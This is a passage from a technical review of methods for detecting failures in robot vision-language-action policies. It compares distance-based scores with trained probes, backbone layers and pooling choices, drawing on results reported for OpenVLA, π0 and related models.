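Mahalanobis scores stay the same however much a layer shrinks the lighting feature, as long as the detector recomputes the mean and covariance from the new features.

The small constant that some detectors add to the diagonal of the covariance matrix changes this. With a constant λ of 0.0001, the shrunken lighting feature contributes 0.005² / (0.001² + 0.0001), or about 0.25, to the score. Without the shrinking, the constant would barely matter, and the feature would contribute 24.8. So weaker lighting information reduces false alarms only in combination with the constant. The effect also depends on the overall scale of the features, because if the shrunken features were all 100 times larger, the contribution would be back at 24.8. Two encoders compared with the same λ could therefore have different false-alarm rates partly because their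 outputs have different scales.

Camera noise and other variation along the same direction have a similar effect to λ, because they keep the spread from shrinking as the lighting change shrinks. If training removes the lighting information completely, so that the features are identical with the blind open or closed, the lighting adds nothing to the score.

Nearest-neighbour detectors behave differently because they commonly use Euclidean distance, which does not divide by the spread. Features with large scales then dominate the distance, as *IDS in Telecommunication Network Using PCA* (2013) notes. In the example, the blind moves the features by 0.5 and the failure moves them by 3, so Euclidean distance scores the failure higher even before any training on actions. Shrinking the lighting feature widens the gap. But if the encoder scaled lighting up tenfold, the blind would move the features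 by 5 and score higher than the failure. The table uses the squared Euclidean distance from the mean as a simple stand-in for the distance to a neighbour.

| Features and scoring rule | Threshold (95%) | Blind opened, success | Lid missed, failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis, original features | 5.99 | 25 | 9 |
| Mahalanobis, lighting shrunk 100-fold | 5.99 | 25 | 9 |
| The same, with λ = 0.0001 | 3.85 | 0.25 | 9 |
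| Mahalanobis, lighting removed | 3.84 | 0 | 9 |
| Euclidean, original features | 3.85 | 0.25 | 9 |
| Euclidean, lighting stretched 10-fold | 5.99 | 25 | 9 |

A policy is trained to reduce errors in its predicted actions. If all the demonstrations have the same lighting, lighting causes no errors during training, so there is little pressure on the network to reduce or remove information about it. Varied demonstrations create that pressure. When Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories from altered scenes, success under camera changes rose from 56% to 93%. This shows that the policy's actions became less sensitive to the camera's position, but its features may still record that position.

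*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) suggests that a trained image classifier's features can retain a lot of information its task doesn't need. The paper splits the classifier's final features into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the training data vary along them. The first nine components were enough to classify images with 94.1% accuracy, while the 10th to 512th gave only 20.5%. Yet unfamiliar images spread out more than familiar ones along these later components, and the Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in directions where the training data vary little.

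Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) provide more direct evidence for robot policies in *VLA-Scope*. They ran a version of OpenVLA, fine-tuned on ten LIBERO tasks, in 1,400 altered scenes, 200 for each of seven kinds of change. They averaged the policy's image tokens from the start of each rollout and trained a linear classifier on these averages to identify the kind of change. On tasks left out of its training, the classifier was right 88% of the time, against about 14% for guessing. The policy's image features therefore still contained information about what had changed in the scene, including lighting and background. The study tested token embeddings rather than the features just before the action output, so the policy might still drop this information on the way there.

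It is also hard to check whether general-purpose encoders keep more irrelevant scene details, such as lighting, than task-trained ones do. CLIP may learn to encode lighting, since a caption may mention a dark room. But DINO is trained to produce similar features for differently coloured versions of the same picture, which would tend to make it less sensitive to lighting. The distinction between general-purpose and task-trained encoders is also partly a matter of degree, since OpenVLA's vision encoder combines two general-purpose networks, SigLIP and DINOv2, which its developers trained further on robot data. A direct test would change only the lighting and compare how far the features of a frozen encoder and of its fine-tuned copy move, relative to how far they move in failures.

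### When the policy depends on the background, or ignores too much

Even if training on actions discarded everything the policy doesn't use, some background information would remain, because many policies use it. For example, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 77% to 4% under new lighting, so an alarm about that change would usually be correct for that policy.

Policies trained on few scenes may also rely on where things were during training. Fei and colleagues found that adding unrelated objects hardly affected several policies, including π0, but moving the target object reduced success sharply. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that picks up a bowl and puts it down where the plate used to be. The features such a policy relies on are tied to its training scene, so a detector that uses them will also respond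 to scene changes.

The same paper includes a real-robot test in which π0.5 had learned to handle a green cup and was then given a black one. The test set has 30 successful and 20 failed rollouts, all with the black cup, so a detector that responded only to the colour change would have scored the successes as highly as the failures.

The opposite problem is that a policy may ignore something it needs. Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. The policies mostly carried on with the original task, for example picking up the alphabet soup when the instruction asked for butter, and success fell almost to zero. If a policy's features contain little about the instruction, they will look just like those from a successful attempt at the original task, and a detector that reads them would miss the failure. The features may still contain the instruction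 even when the actions ignore it, but relying on them to detect this kind of mistake is risky.

### Alarm rates under controlled shifts

Controlled shifts let researchers measure how much these problems matter. Zhu and colleagues trained one classifier to name the kind of change and a second to flag whether a scene had changed at all. The second classifier, which used the initial image and instruction tokens, flagged 6.2% of 500 unaltered scenes and 84.6% of the altered ones. OpenVLA succeeded in 751 of the 1,400 altered rollouts and failed in the other 649.

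They use this flag to decide when to run a failure predictor, not as an alarm. The classifier flagged 604 of the failures and 580 of the successes, so a robot that stopped at every flag would have caught 93% of failures but also stopped 77% of successful rollouts. It flagged all 200 scenes with camera changes, including the 45 in which the policy succeeded. For layout changes, where 145 of 200 rollouts succeeded, it flagged 61%.

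The flag needs examples of altered scenes for training. A detector that used only unaltered scenes, scoring each new scene by its similarity to the nearest one, separated altered from unaltered scenes less well, with a ROC-AUC of 82% against the flag's 95%. It isn't clear that being better at detecting altered scenes makes for a better failure detector, because many altered rollouts succeed.

Their failure predictor combines the predicted kind of change, measurements of the robot's commands, and the policy's final-layer features averaged over the rollout so far. After 60 actions, the kind of change alone gave a ROC-AUC of 67%, and the full predictor gave 85%. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the full predictor's output at that point caught 71% of failures and wrongly flagged 12.5% of successes. But a robot that stopped at the first alarm would have stopped earlier in many rollouts. Counting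 any alarm up to the 60th action, the predictor caught 84% of failures and wrongly flagged 51% of successes, and later alarms could only raise both figures.

The predictor also gives no score when the first classifier labels the scene unaltered. This excluded 45 of the 649 failures in altered scenes, and it would exclude most failures in ordinary scenes, where OpenVLA often fails.

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a linear probe on OpenVLA's features from rollouts in which a black rectangle covered part of the image. The probe ranked the steps just before a failure above earlier steps with a ROC-AUC of 97%, but the ROC-AUC fell to 69% when they shifted the camera image instead. The 97% is probably too high, because the test rollouts started from the same simulator states as the training rollouts. A probe trained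 on one kind of visual change may partly learn signs of that change.

In unaltered scenes, the same probe raised an average of 3.3 separate warnings per rollout, even though warnings were active for only 2.6% of steps. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for individual steps, which does not limit warnings over a whole rollout.

They also changed the colours of the image, and the policy succeeded in all 100 rollouts. This is hard to explain, since it succeeded in only 57 of 100 rollouts without the change. They conclude that this condition cannot test detection, because ROC-AUC needs some failures. But it is ideal for testing false alarms, because every alarm would have been false.

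#### Adding altered scenes to the detector's data

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) started from the *SAFE* probe and kept the policy's features but changed the data. They added rollouts from what they call contrast sets to the probe's training data, its calibration data, or both. In simulation, these sets were familiar LIBERO tasks with an unrelated object on the table or a reworded instruction. They reran the policy after each change because its actions might differ. They then tested on 2,406 LIBERO-Plus rollouts.

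They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rather than detection and false-alarm rates. For π0, they note that recall was 100% at every threshold in almost all versions. When recall is 100%, precision equals F1 / (2 − F1), and the false-alarm rate can be calculated from precision and the test set's 1,546 successes and 860 failures. At a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the original detector had an F1 of 0.807, which implies a precision of 68% and false alarms in about 27% of successes. With contrast sets in both training and calibration, F1 was 0.895 and the implied false-alarm rate was about 13%. With contrast sets in only one of the two, the implied rate was about 15% either way.

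The table lists these figures alongside those from *VLA-Scope*. Its column for unaltered scenes shows a measured rate for the shift flag but the calibration target for the π0 detectors.

| Detector | False alarms, unaltered scenes | False alarms, altered scenes | Detection, altered scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift flag used as an alarm, OpenVLA | 6% of all scenes | 77% | 93% |
| Failure predictor, any alarm by action 60, OpenVLA | not reported | 51% | 84% |
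| *SAFE* detector, π0 | 10% target | about 27% | about 100% |
| The same with contrast sets, π0 | 10% target | about 13% | about 100% |

In the worked example, changing only the threshold stopped the lighting from raising a false alarm, but the detector then missed the failure. Here, adding contrast sets to calibration alone nearly halved the false alarms without missing any failures, so the failed rollouts must have scored well above most successful ones. This may be partly because failed LIBERO rollouts are longer.

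The ROC-AUC values that Rajaprakash and colleagues report cover only the part of the curve that their thresholds reached, so 0.5 is not chance level. When recall is always 100%, the value measures only how wide a range of false-alarm rates the thresholds covered.

They also tried altered lighting (warm and dim, cool and bright, or nearly dark) and red, blue or marble tabletops. Adding these to the extra objects and reworded instructions generally lowered F1. The number of training updates stayed the same, so each example counted for less as they added more kinds of change. Still, the result suggests that training a detector on more lighting conditions does not automatically make it better at ignoring light.

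On a real robot, the main problem was missed failures. The tests included new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and altered starting positions, and π0 had only 20 demonstrations for fine-tuning. At the 10% target, the original detector's F1 was 0.17, which implies it caught only about one failure in ten, assuming its alarms were at least as accurate as random ones. Using contrast sets in both training and calibration raised the share of failures caught to about one in five. Averaged over all thresholds, every version had a lower F1 than a detector that always raises an alarm. The test had few successful rollouts, so it gives weaker evidence than simulation for ranking the versions. But a scene change can evidently also push the scores of failed rollouts below the threshold.

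## Early, middle and late layers of the backbone

Zhu and colleagues used the token embeddings of OpenVLA's backbone to identify the kind of scene change and its last layer to predict failure. Without the last layer's features, the ROC-AUC of their failure predictor after 60 actions fell from 85% to 79%, so those features contain information that the robot's commands and the kind of scene change don't. They did not try the layers in between, although the backbone has 32 layers.

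### Arguments for late and middle layers

OpenVLA computes its next movement from the last layer's output, so anything that affects the movement has to be present in that layer. Late layers have also had more chances to combine the image with the instruction. OpenVLA's vision encoder processes the picture without the instruction, so the image tokens that enter the backbone can't show that the robot is reaching for the wrong object. When Zhu and colleagues gave their shift classifier only these image tokens, it flagged 18 of 200 scenes with a changed instruction, not many more than the 12 or so expected from its false-alarm rate. When they added the instruction's tokens, it flagged 170. Those tokens are enough to detect an unusual instruction, but detecting that the robot is doing something other than what the instruction asks requires comparing the image with the instruction, which happens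 in the backbone's layers.

The argument for middle layers is that the last layers of a language model prepare the choice of the next token, and information that doesn't affect this choice may fade there. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research on language models, including *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), that found intermediate layers often hold the most semantically rich features for other tasks.

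Something similar could happen in a robot policy. Zhu and colleagues saw OpenVLA issue lifting and transport commands as if it had grasped an object when it hadn't. The features behind those commands may look much like those from a successful lift. If so, a detector that reads the last layer would miss the failure, but a middle layer might still encode that the gripper is empty.

It's less clear what "close to the action" means in π0.5, because its action expert has access to the backbone's features at every layer. If the expert gets these features through attention inside each layer, it uses the input to each layer and never the output of the last one. That output would then be further from the action than the layers before it.

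### Training a detector from one label per rollout

Park and colleagues tested the effect of depth by training the same detector, a supervised probe called Hide-and-Seek, on each layer of OpenVLA. Hide-and-Seek's training method deals with a weakness of the usual labels. People label a whole rollout as a success or a failure, but a failed rollout usually begins with many normal steps. A probe trained to give every step of a failed rollout a high score also learns to treat ordinary reaching as a sign of failure.

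Hide-and-Seek instead compares the highest scores of two rollouts, one failed and one successful. With a margin m, the loss for the pair is

max(0, m − highest score in the failed rollout + highest score in the successful rollout).

Suppose the scores in a failed rollout are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and the highest score in a successful one is 0.3. With m = 1, the loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. Training can lower it by raising the 0.8 or lowering the 0.3. The other scores don't affect the loss, so training doesn't require labels for when the robot went wrong.

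A second loss term pushes the probe to score steps higher after the failure begins than before it. It takes the sharpest rise in the score as the start of the failure, which in the example is the jump from 0.2 to 0.8. The score averages about 0.17 before that point and 0.75 from there on. The term penalises the probe only if the gap between these averages is smaller than another margin, 0.2 for OpenVLA, so it adds nothing here. Park and colleagues add this term only after 50 of the 300 training epochs, because the position of the sharpest rise means little early in training. On OpenVLA's failed rollouts, the sharpest rise came on average 42% of the way through, fairly close to the average of 40% for the start of the failure as GPT-5.2 identified it from the videos.

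The probe is a single-layer LSTM with 256 hidden units, followed by a linear output between 0 and 1. Its input is one vector for each window of four timesteps. Park and colleagues build this vector from the seven tokens that OpenVLA generates for each action, one for each dimension of the movement. Each token has a vector of 4,096 numbers at each of the 32 layers, which makes 224 vectors per timestep. By default, they average all 224.

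Their threshold is a band that varies with time, much like the one Xu and colleagues use. They average results over target false-alarm rates of 15, 20 and 25%, which are higher than the 5 or 10% in most of the earlier experiments.

### One layer at a time

In the layer sweep, Park and colleagues trained a separate detector on the features of each layer, from 0 to 31, instead of on the average over layers. They used LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer LIBERO tasks on which OpenVLA succeeds in 51% of rollouts.

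Layers 20 to 31 generally gave higher and steadier balanced accuracy than the early layers, and the good layers were within about 3 percentage points of each other. Averaging over all layers gave 85.2% on tasks from the detector's training set and 83.4% on new tasks, which matched or beat the best single layer in both cases.

The sweep supports avoiding the early layers, but not the idea that the middle of the backbone is best. The layers that perform well are roughly the last third, and the differences among them are within the noise, so there is little reason to prefer one to another. Across three random seeds, the balanced accuracy of the averaged features had a standard deviation of 5.1 points on familiar tasks and 3.6 on new ones, which puts the standard error of a three-seed mean at 2 to 3 points. Comparing layers on the same seeds would cancel some of this noise, but a 3-point lead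 for the best of 32 layers would still be weak evidence that the layer is better.

Other choices had a larger effect. Replacing the LSTM with a network that scores each timestep independently lowered balanced accuracy on OpenVLA, averaged over familiar and new tasks, from 84.3% to 76.5%. Labeling every step of a failed rollout as a failure lowered it by 19.4 points.

The comparison may also slightly favour the averaged features. Park and colleagues tuned the learning rate, LSTM size and other settings on OpenVLA and LIBERO-10, presumably with the averaged features, since they are the default. A single layer might have done better with settings tuned for it.

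#### Why the early layers still work

Early layers may perform poorly partly because of which tokens the detector uses. Features at an action token start out representing little more than the token itself and gain information about the image layer by layer, so they contain little of that information in early layers. Image tokens contain plenty of information about the scene even in early layers, so a layer sweep over image tokens could give different results.

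The curve may lack a steep climb because many failures on LIBERO-10 are easy to recognise at any depth. Among the OpenVLA failures that Park and colleagues illustrate, one robot misses the soup can and stops moving, and another gets stuck after placing a mug. A robot that has stopped moving keeps producing nearly the same action tokens, and a detector with a memory could pick this up from the first layer. Failed LIBERO rollouts are also longer, which may help detection at every layer.

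*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Gemini to sort videos of failed rollouts into ten failure types. The LIBERO-10 rollouts came from π0.5 and GR00T, and half of them had part of the main camera's view blocked. The robot was stuck or made no progress in 25% of π0.5's failures and 30% of GR00T's, and it acted on the wrong object in 0% and 2%. On LIBERO-X, a harder benchmark, 37% of GR00T's failures involved the wrong object. If OpenVLA's failures on LIBERO-10 are similar, the sweep contained few failures of the kind that late layers should be best at revealing, and a sweep on LIBERO-X might favour those layers more.

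### What averaging over layers does

A layer in these backbones doesn't replace its input. It computes an update and adds it to the vector it received, an arrangement that engineers call a residual connection. If x is the vector that enters the backbone and u_k is the update from layer k, the output of layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = x + u_0 + u_1 + … + u_ℓ.

Averaging the outputs of layers 0 to 31 therefore gives

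x + (32/32) u_0 + (31/32) u_1 + … + (1/32) u_31.

The average includes every update, but the weights fall steadily with depth. The update from layer 20 has a weight of 12/32, or 0.375, and the last one contributes little unless it is very large. The good result for averaging is a little surprising, because the average gives the most weight to updates from the layers that did worst on their own. Possible explanations are that the later updates are much larger than the early ones, or that the LSTM can extract the useful part of the average whatever its weight.

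Park and colleagues adopted averaging mainly because it removes the need to choose a layer for each policy, which is a good practical reason. Picking a layer by its test results also risks a higher false-alarm rate on new rollouts than the test showed. But their evidence for averaging covers only one policy. They took features from the action head for π0 and π0.5, so they did not measure how depth in the backbone affects detection in either model.

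### Classifiers at several depths

Instead of averaging several layers, *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate classifier on each of three layers and combines their predictions by voting. The layers come from PaliGemma2-mix-3B, a general vision-language model with three billion parameters, rather than from the robot's policy. The model is fine-tuned to answer "success" or "fail" when given a rollout and an instruction. It receives a few frames from the rollout joined into one image, so it judges the attempt as a whole and does not raise an alarm partway through.

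The failures are also unusual because the robot competently completes a task, but not the one in the instruction. Grislain and colleagues created them by taking successful demonstrations from CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, and pairing half of them with the wrong instruction from the same category, such as "lift the blue block" for a robot that lifts the red one.

The vision-language model was first fine-tuned and then frozen. Three classifiers were then trained on it at evenly spaced depths, each with its own attention module to pool the tokens of its layer. For the final decision, each classifier gets one vote and the model's own answer gets two, so the model's answer stands unless all three classifiers disagree with it.

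Adding the classifiers raised accuracy from 85.7% to 90.6% with one camera view, and from 82.3% to 88.2% with two. The published figures are consistent with a test set of 203 rollouts, 106 of them successes. With those counts, one can calculate the detection and false-alarm rates from the precision and recall, which Grislain and colleagues calculate for successes.

| System | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
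| --- | --- | --- |
| One view, fine-tuned model only | 83 of 97 (86%) | 15 of 106 (14%) |
| One view, with three classifiers | 84 of 97 (87%) | 6 of 106 (6%) |
| Two views, fine-tuned model only | 80 of 97 (82%) | 19 of 106 (18%) |
| Two views, with three classifiers | 81 of 97 (84%) | 8 of 106 (8%) |

Nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The classifiers caught only one more failure in each case.

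Grislain and colleagues attribute the improvement to using different levels of abstraction, in contrast to *SAFE*, which uses only the final layer. Their ablation can't establish this, because the classifiers differ from the model's own answer not only in depth but also in having extra parameters, a second round of training and their own way of pooling tokens. Three classifiers on the same late layer might have helped as much, since voting often corrects individual errors. Testing the explanation would require a version with all three classifiers at one depth, and a version with a single classifier at each depth in turn.

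The classifiers also didn't transfer well from simulation to real robots. On real rollouts from the DROID dataset, classifiers trained only on CALVIN reached 56% accuracy with one view and 62% with two. When Grislain and colleagues trained the classifiers on DROID instead, without changing the fine-tuned model, accuracy rose to 71% and 74%. This suggests that the layers contained usable information about real rollouts, but that training on simulated data had led the classifiers to rely on the wrong features.

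### Trained probes and distance scores at different depths

Park et al. and Grislain et al. both used trained classifiers. Detectors that score unfamiliarity, for example by Mahalanobis distance, may respond differently to layer depth because of residual connections. Neither study tests this hypothesis.

Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so information from an early layer is still present later unless an update cancels it. A trained probe can learn which direction in the feature space contains that information and ignore the rest. It could therefore find much the same signal at many depths, which would produce a flat curve like the one for OpenVLA. A distance score fitted only to successful rollouts has no failure examples from which to learn the relevant direction, so every direction in which the features vary contributes to the score.

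Suppose a layer has d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a failure shifts one of them by 3 and leaves the others unchanged. A probe that uses only that feature separates failures from successes with a ROC-AUC of about 98%, whatever d is. The squared Mahalanobis distance sums the squared deviations of all d features, so random variation in the others makes the shift harder to detect as d grows.

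| Features that vary at the layer | ROC-AUC, probe on the right feature | ROC-AUC, Mahalanobis distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | 97% |
| 10 | 98% | 85% |
| 100 | 98% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 56% |

If the number of features that vary changes from layer to layer, the distance score could work well at one layer and be close to useless at another, even if the failure signal is equally strong at both. We can't tell from the calculation which layer would be better. Late layers might add variation unrelated to failure, or they might reduce it by dropping details of the scene.

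An invertible linear transformation of the features does not change the Mahalanobis score, so the score changes with depth mainly because layers bring in information from other tokens and transform it nonlinearly.

The advantage of a trained probe also has limits. With a few hundred rollouts and 4,096 features, a probe may learn a direction that separates the training rollouts by chance, or one that works only under the training conditions. The latter seems to have happened with Mahato and Ren's linear probe, which did much worse under a new kind of visual change. A layer can therefore contain failure information that the probe hasn't learned to read correctly.

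Depth should also matter to a distance score because wrong-instruction failures, like those in I-FailSense, pair an ordinary image with an ordinary instruction. Distances computed separately on the image tokens and the instruction tokens at the entrance to the backbone would therefore look normal. The score could detect the mismatch only at a layer that has already combined the two. A linear probe trained at the entrance would have the same difficulty, though a nonlinear probe with enough capacity could learn to compare the image with the instruction.

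#### Distances and probes on the same layer

Podolinsky and colleagues compared trained probes to distance scores on the same backbone features, which shows how far the two methods can differ at a fixed layer. They used layer 18 of π0.5, the last layer of its backbone, and layer 16 of GR00T-N1.7. At each policy step, they averaged the tokens of each camera and of the instruction separately and joined the three averages into one vector of 6,144 numbers. They say they did not compare layers systematically and leave that comparison, including layers in the action expert, to future work.

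The paper's own probe, VLA-TuG, is an LSTM trained only on the steps up to the moment when a failure becomes apparent. The paper counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes by that moment. The table gives the share of failures caught, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that raised an alarm at the start of randomly chosen rollouts would get 20%.

| Benchmark and policy | Mahalanobis, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | Mahalanobis, new tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks |
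| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 86% | 75% | 40% | 48% |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 71% | 71% | 29% | 47% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks, GR00T | 70% | 68% | 31% | 40% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations, GR00T | 64% | 67% | 22% | 47% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills, GR00T | 71% | 68% | 16% | 39% |
| Real robot, GR00T | 43% | 48% | 20% | 26% |

On familiar tasks, the distance did about as well as the probe, and on LIBERO-10 with π0.5 it did better. On new tasks, it did worse than the probe in every comparison. Some of these gaps are unreliable, since VLA-TuG's result on new LIBERO-10 tasks with π0.5 has a standard deviation of 21 points. But on new skills, the distance was no better than random alarms, while the probe still caught 39% of failures in time.

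Park and colleagues saw the same pattern with OpenVLA. The balanced accuracy of their Mahalanobis baseline fell from 67.0% on familiar tasks to 51.3% on new ones, while Hide-and-Seek's fell only from 85.2% to 83.4%.

These comparisons are a weak test of the hypothesis because the distance scores in both papers use failed rollouts as well as successful ones. Podolinsky and colleagues use the difference between two distances taken from *SAFE*. Subtracting removes much of the contribution from features that vary in the same way in successes and failures, so the score can partly pick out the directions that distinguish them. This may be why the distance held up so well on familiar tasks despite using 6,144 features. A distance fitted only to successes would lack this advantage, and its dependence on depth is the hardest to predict.

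One could test the hypothesis by repeating Park and colleagues' sweep of the same 32 layers with three scoring rules: the trained probe, the distance fitted to successes alone, and the difference between two distances. If residual connections explain the flat curve, the probe's results should vary little with depth, and those of the distance fitted to successes should vary most. Running the same sweep on π0.5 would also show whether the backbone's last layer, which Podolinsky and colleagues used, is a good choice when the action expert has access to every layer.

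## Features from the action head and how they are pooled

π0.5's action expert turns the backbone's features into actions, so the expert's features are closer to the robot's next movement than even those from the backbone's last layer. A detector can read them instead of the backbone's, but the expert outputs many vectors for each decision, and they depend partly on the random noise it starts from.

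### One vector per token, or a grid of vectors

In OpenVLA and π0-FAST, the *SAFE* detector reads the last transformer layer, which yields one vector per generated token. OpenVLA generates seven tokens for a single movement. π0-FAST's tokens encode a whole chunk of movements in compressed form, so the number of tokens varies between decisions.

π0 yields a grid of vectors, with a row for each future action and a column for each flow step. As *AdaVLA* (2026) describes, the backbone of such a policy processes the images, the instruction and the robot's state once per decision, and the action expert draws on the stored results through attention. The expert itself runs again at every flow step. In the tests for *MambaAct* (2026), which used the common number of ten steps, these runs took up 70.1% of the time π0.5 needed for a decision.

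A final linear layer turns each vector into a velocity. In the policies that Seligmann and colleagues tested, each vector has 1,024 numbers and each velocity has a few dozen at most, so most directions in the feature space have no effect on the action. They note that last-layer features accumulate values from all the earlier layers, and that the final layer learns to discard what isn't needed. Last-layer features can therefore still contain details of the scene that don't affect the robot's action, and those details also affect the Mahalanobis distance.

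### Pooling options

A probe or a distance score needs a single vector per decision. The *SAFE* researchers tried four ways of getting one from a list of vectors:

- First: keep only the first vector.
- Last: keep only the last vector.
- Mean: average all the vectors.
- First and last: join the two into one vector of twice the length.

These options keep different information. OpenVLA computes its first vector before it generates any part of the action, and uses its last vector to predict the gripper command. For π0, the researchers pooled separately over future actions and over flow steps. Taking the first future action at the last flow step gives the features for the robot's next movement in nearly final form. Averaging over all future actions and flow steps mixes near movements with distant ones. If a failure changes the vector for only one of 50 future actions, the average changes by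 a fiftieth as much.

For π0-FAST, they also compared features from before and after the final normalisation, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each feature by a learned factor. This discards the vector's length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) become identical. Because of this, normalisation can change Mahalanobis scores, which an invertible linear layer can't do.

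For each detector and benchmark, the researchers chose the option with the highest ROC-AUC on held-out rollouts of familiar tasks. They name the options but give no scores for the rejected ones, so their results don't show how much pooling matters. On the real robot, they skipped the search and averaged the token vectors after normalisation.

The search probably inflated the scores on familiar tasks. For π0 on LIBERO, it covered 135 combinations of pooling and training settings for each probe and 18 for the Mahalanobis distance. The held-out set had 140 rollouts, with only about 20 failures at π0's usual success rate. With so few failures, the best of 135 combinations likely scored highest partly by luck. The scores on new tasks don't have this problem, because the researchers did not use those tasks to choose the settings.

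### The experiments behind SAFE

For each policy, the simulated tests on LIBERO-10 used 50 rollouts of each of the ten tasks. The researchers set aside three tasks at random as new ones. They trained the detectors on 60% of the rollouts from the other seven tasks and used the remaining 40% to choose settings and calibrate thresholds.

They also ran a version of π0 in SimplerEnv, a simulator that closely imitates real robot setups, with two kinds of robot arm. Each arm had four tasks, one of them new to the detector, and 100 rollouts per task. They left out a fifth task for one arm because the policy succeeded in 98% of its rollouts, leaving too few failures.

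The real-robot test used π0-FAST on a Franka arm without further training. The researchers designed 13 tasks, such as putting a lid on a pot or unfolding a cloth, collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each, and treated three tasks as new. They repeated the simulated tests with three random splits of the tasks and the real-robot test with five.

The MLP probe gives each timestep a value between 0 and 1 and sums these values over the rollout. Training pushes the running sum up in failed rollouts and down in successful ones. The LSTM probe outputs a value between 0 and 1 without summing. Either probe trains in under a minute and adds less than a millisecond per decision, so nearly all the effort of building such a detector goes into collecting labelled failures.

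### The "failure zone"

The idea for *SAFE* came from a t-SNE plot of π0-FAST's features on LIBERO-10. t-SNE draws a flat map in which similar vectors lie close together. Failed rollouts from different tasks landed in the same region, which the paper calls the "failure zone". In one rollout, the features stayed outside this region while the robot worked normally and entered it after the robot dropped a pot. t-SNE did not use the success and failure labels, so the grouping comes from the features.

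The zone seems to reflect one kind of failure, though. When π0-FAST fails on LIBERO, its actions usually become unstable and the arm moves into odd positions outside the camera's view. OpenVLA's arm more often freezes or shakes in place, and its failures form small clusters scattered over the map. For the Franka arm, the map does not separate successes from failures. The researchers suspect that these failures have no common meaning because the tasks are more diverse.

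An arm that has left the image is easy to detect from the image alone. A general-purpose encoder might group those failures just as well, but the researchers did not test one. The plot is therefore better evidence that π0-FAST's failures resemble each other than that the action head contains a general representation of failure.

The table shows how ROC-AUC varies with the policy when the scoring rule, Mahalanobis distance on last-layer features, stays the same. It also gives the standard deviation across splits.

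| Policy and benchmark | Policy's success rate | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 54% | 62.0% ± 5.1 | 58.9% ± 4.2 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 60% | 93.6% ± 2.3 | 83.8% ± 7.2 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 85% | 77.1% ± 8.6 | 74.3% ± 12.6 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 40 to 88% by task | 88.4% ± 2.8 | 52.8% ± 32.0 |
| π0-FAST, Franka arm | 50% by design | 75.5% ± 4.1 | 53.9% ± 5.1 |

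On the same LIBERO tasks, the distance is nearly useless for detecting failures with OpenVLA and very good with π0-FAST. The MLP probe also does worst on OpenVLA, at 73% on familiar tasks against 90% for π0-FAST, so the gap isn't specific to the distance. It could come from the architecture, the pooling or the way each policy fails. Judging by the maps, the way they fail seems most likely to me.

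On the Franka arm, the detector read features from the same place in π0-FAST as on LIBERO, but its ROC-AUC on familiar tasks fell from 93.6% to 75.5%. On new tasks, the MLP probe did best, at 64% ± 6, and most of the other methods were close to chance. A read-out point that works well in a simulator with one dominant kind of failure may therefore work poorly on a real robot with many kinds.

Some of the good result for π0-FAST on LIBERO may come from cues other than the robot's mistakes. The MLP probe raised an alarm for 40% of the failures just after the first timestep, before the robot could have done anything wrong, so it must have responded to the starting scene, the task or the policy's first plan. Such early alarms can be useful if they show that the policy can't handle the situation, but a probe could also learn which tasks are hard. π0-FAST on LIBERO was also one of the three benchmarks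 where the false-alarm rate on new tasks exceeded its target.

The failure signal in the action head may depend largely on how strongly the policy favors one direction of movement. *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes probes on the action expert of π0.5 during LIBERO tasks. The confidence of a probe for movement direction was the strongest failure signal, and probes for gripper state were weaker.

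### Random noise in the features

OpenVLA and π0-FAST have no counterpart to the starting noise of a flow-matching expert. Let A be a chunk of actions, ε a sample of random noise, and τ the flow time, which runs from 0 to 1. As *π_RL* (2025) sets out, the expert learns from mixtures of the two,

A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε.

At inference, the expert starts at τ = 0 from newly sampled noise ε, so its features at every step depend on ε as well as on what the robot sees.

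The noise ε adds variation that doesn't help a failure detector. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 across ordinary observations, and the noise adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 2. The total standard deviation is √5, or about 2.2, so a failure that shifts the feature by 4 shifts it by only 1.8 standard deviations instead of 4. Averaging over the ten flow steps reduces the noise less than averaging over ten independent samples would, because all ten steps depend on the same initial ε.

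The remedy of Seligmann and colleagues is to use one fixed noise sample and read the features at the first flow step, where τ = 0. This works because the mixture of noise and action is pure noise there in every scene. At τ = 0.5, half of the mixture is the action itself, so a fixed mixture that suits reaching to the left would be implausible when the object is on the right, and the features would look unusual because of that mismatch rather than because of the scene. The direction of time can differ in other software. *MambaAct* runs it from 1 down to 0, so the pure-noise step there is at 1.

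The expert's extra run can happen alongside normal action generation. The whole VLA-FAIL detector, which also measures how much successive action chunks disagree, increased the delay per decision from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5 and from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA. Generating the real actions from the fixed sample too would avoid the extra run, but the policy would then always produce the same action in the same situation, even where several would work.

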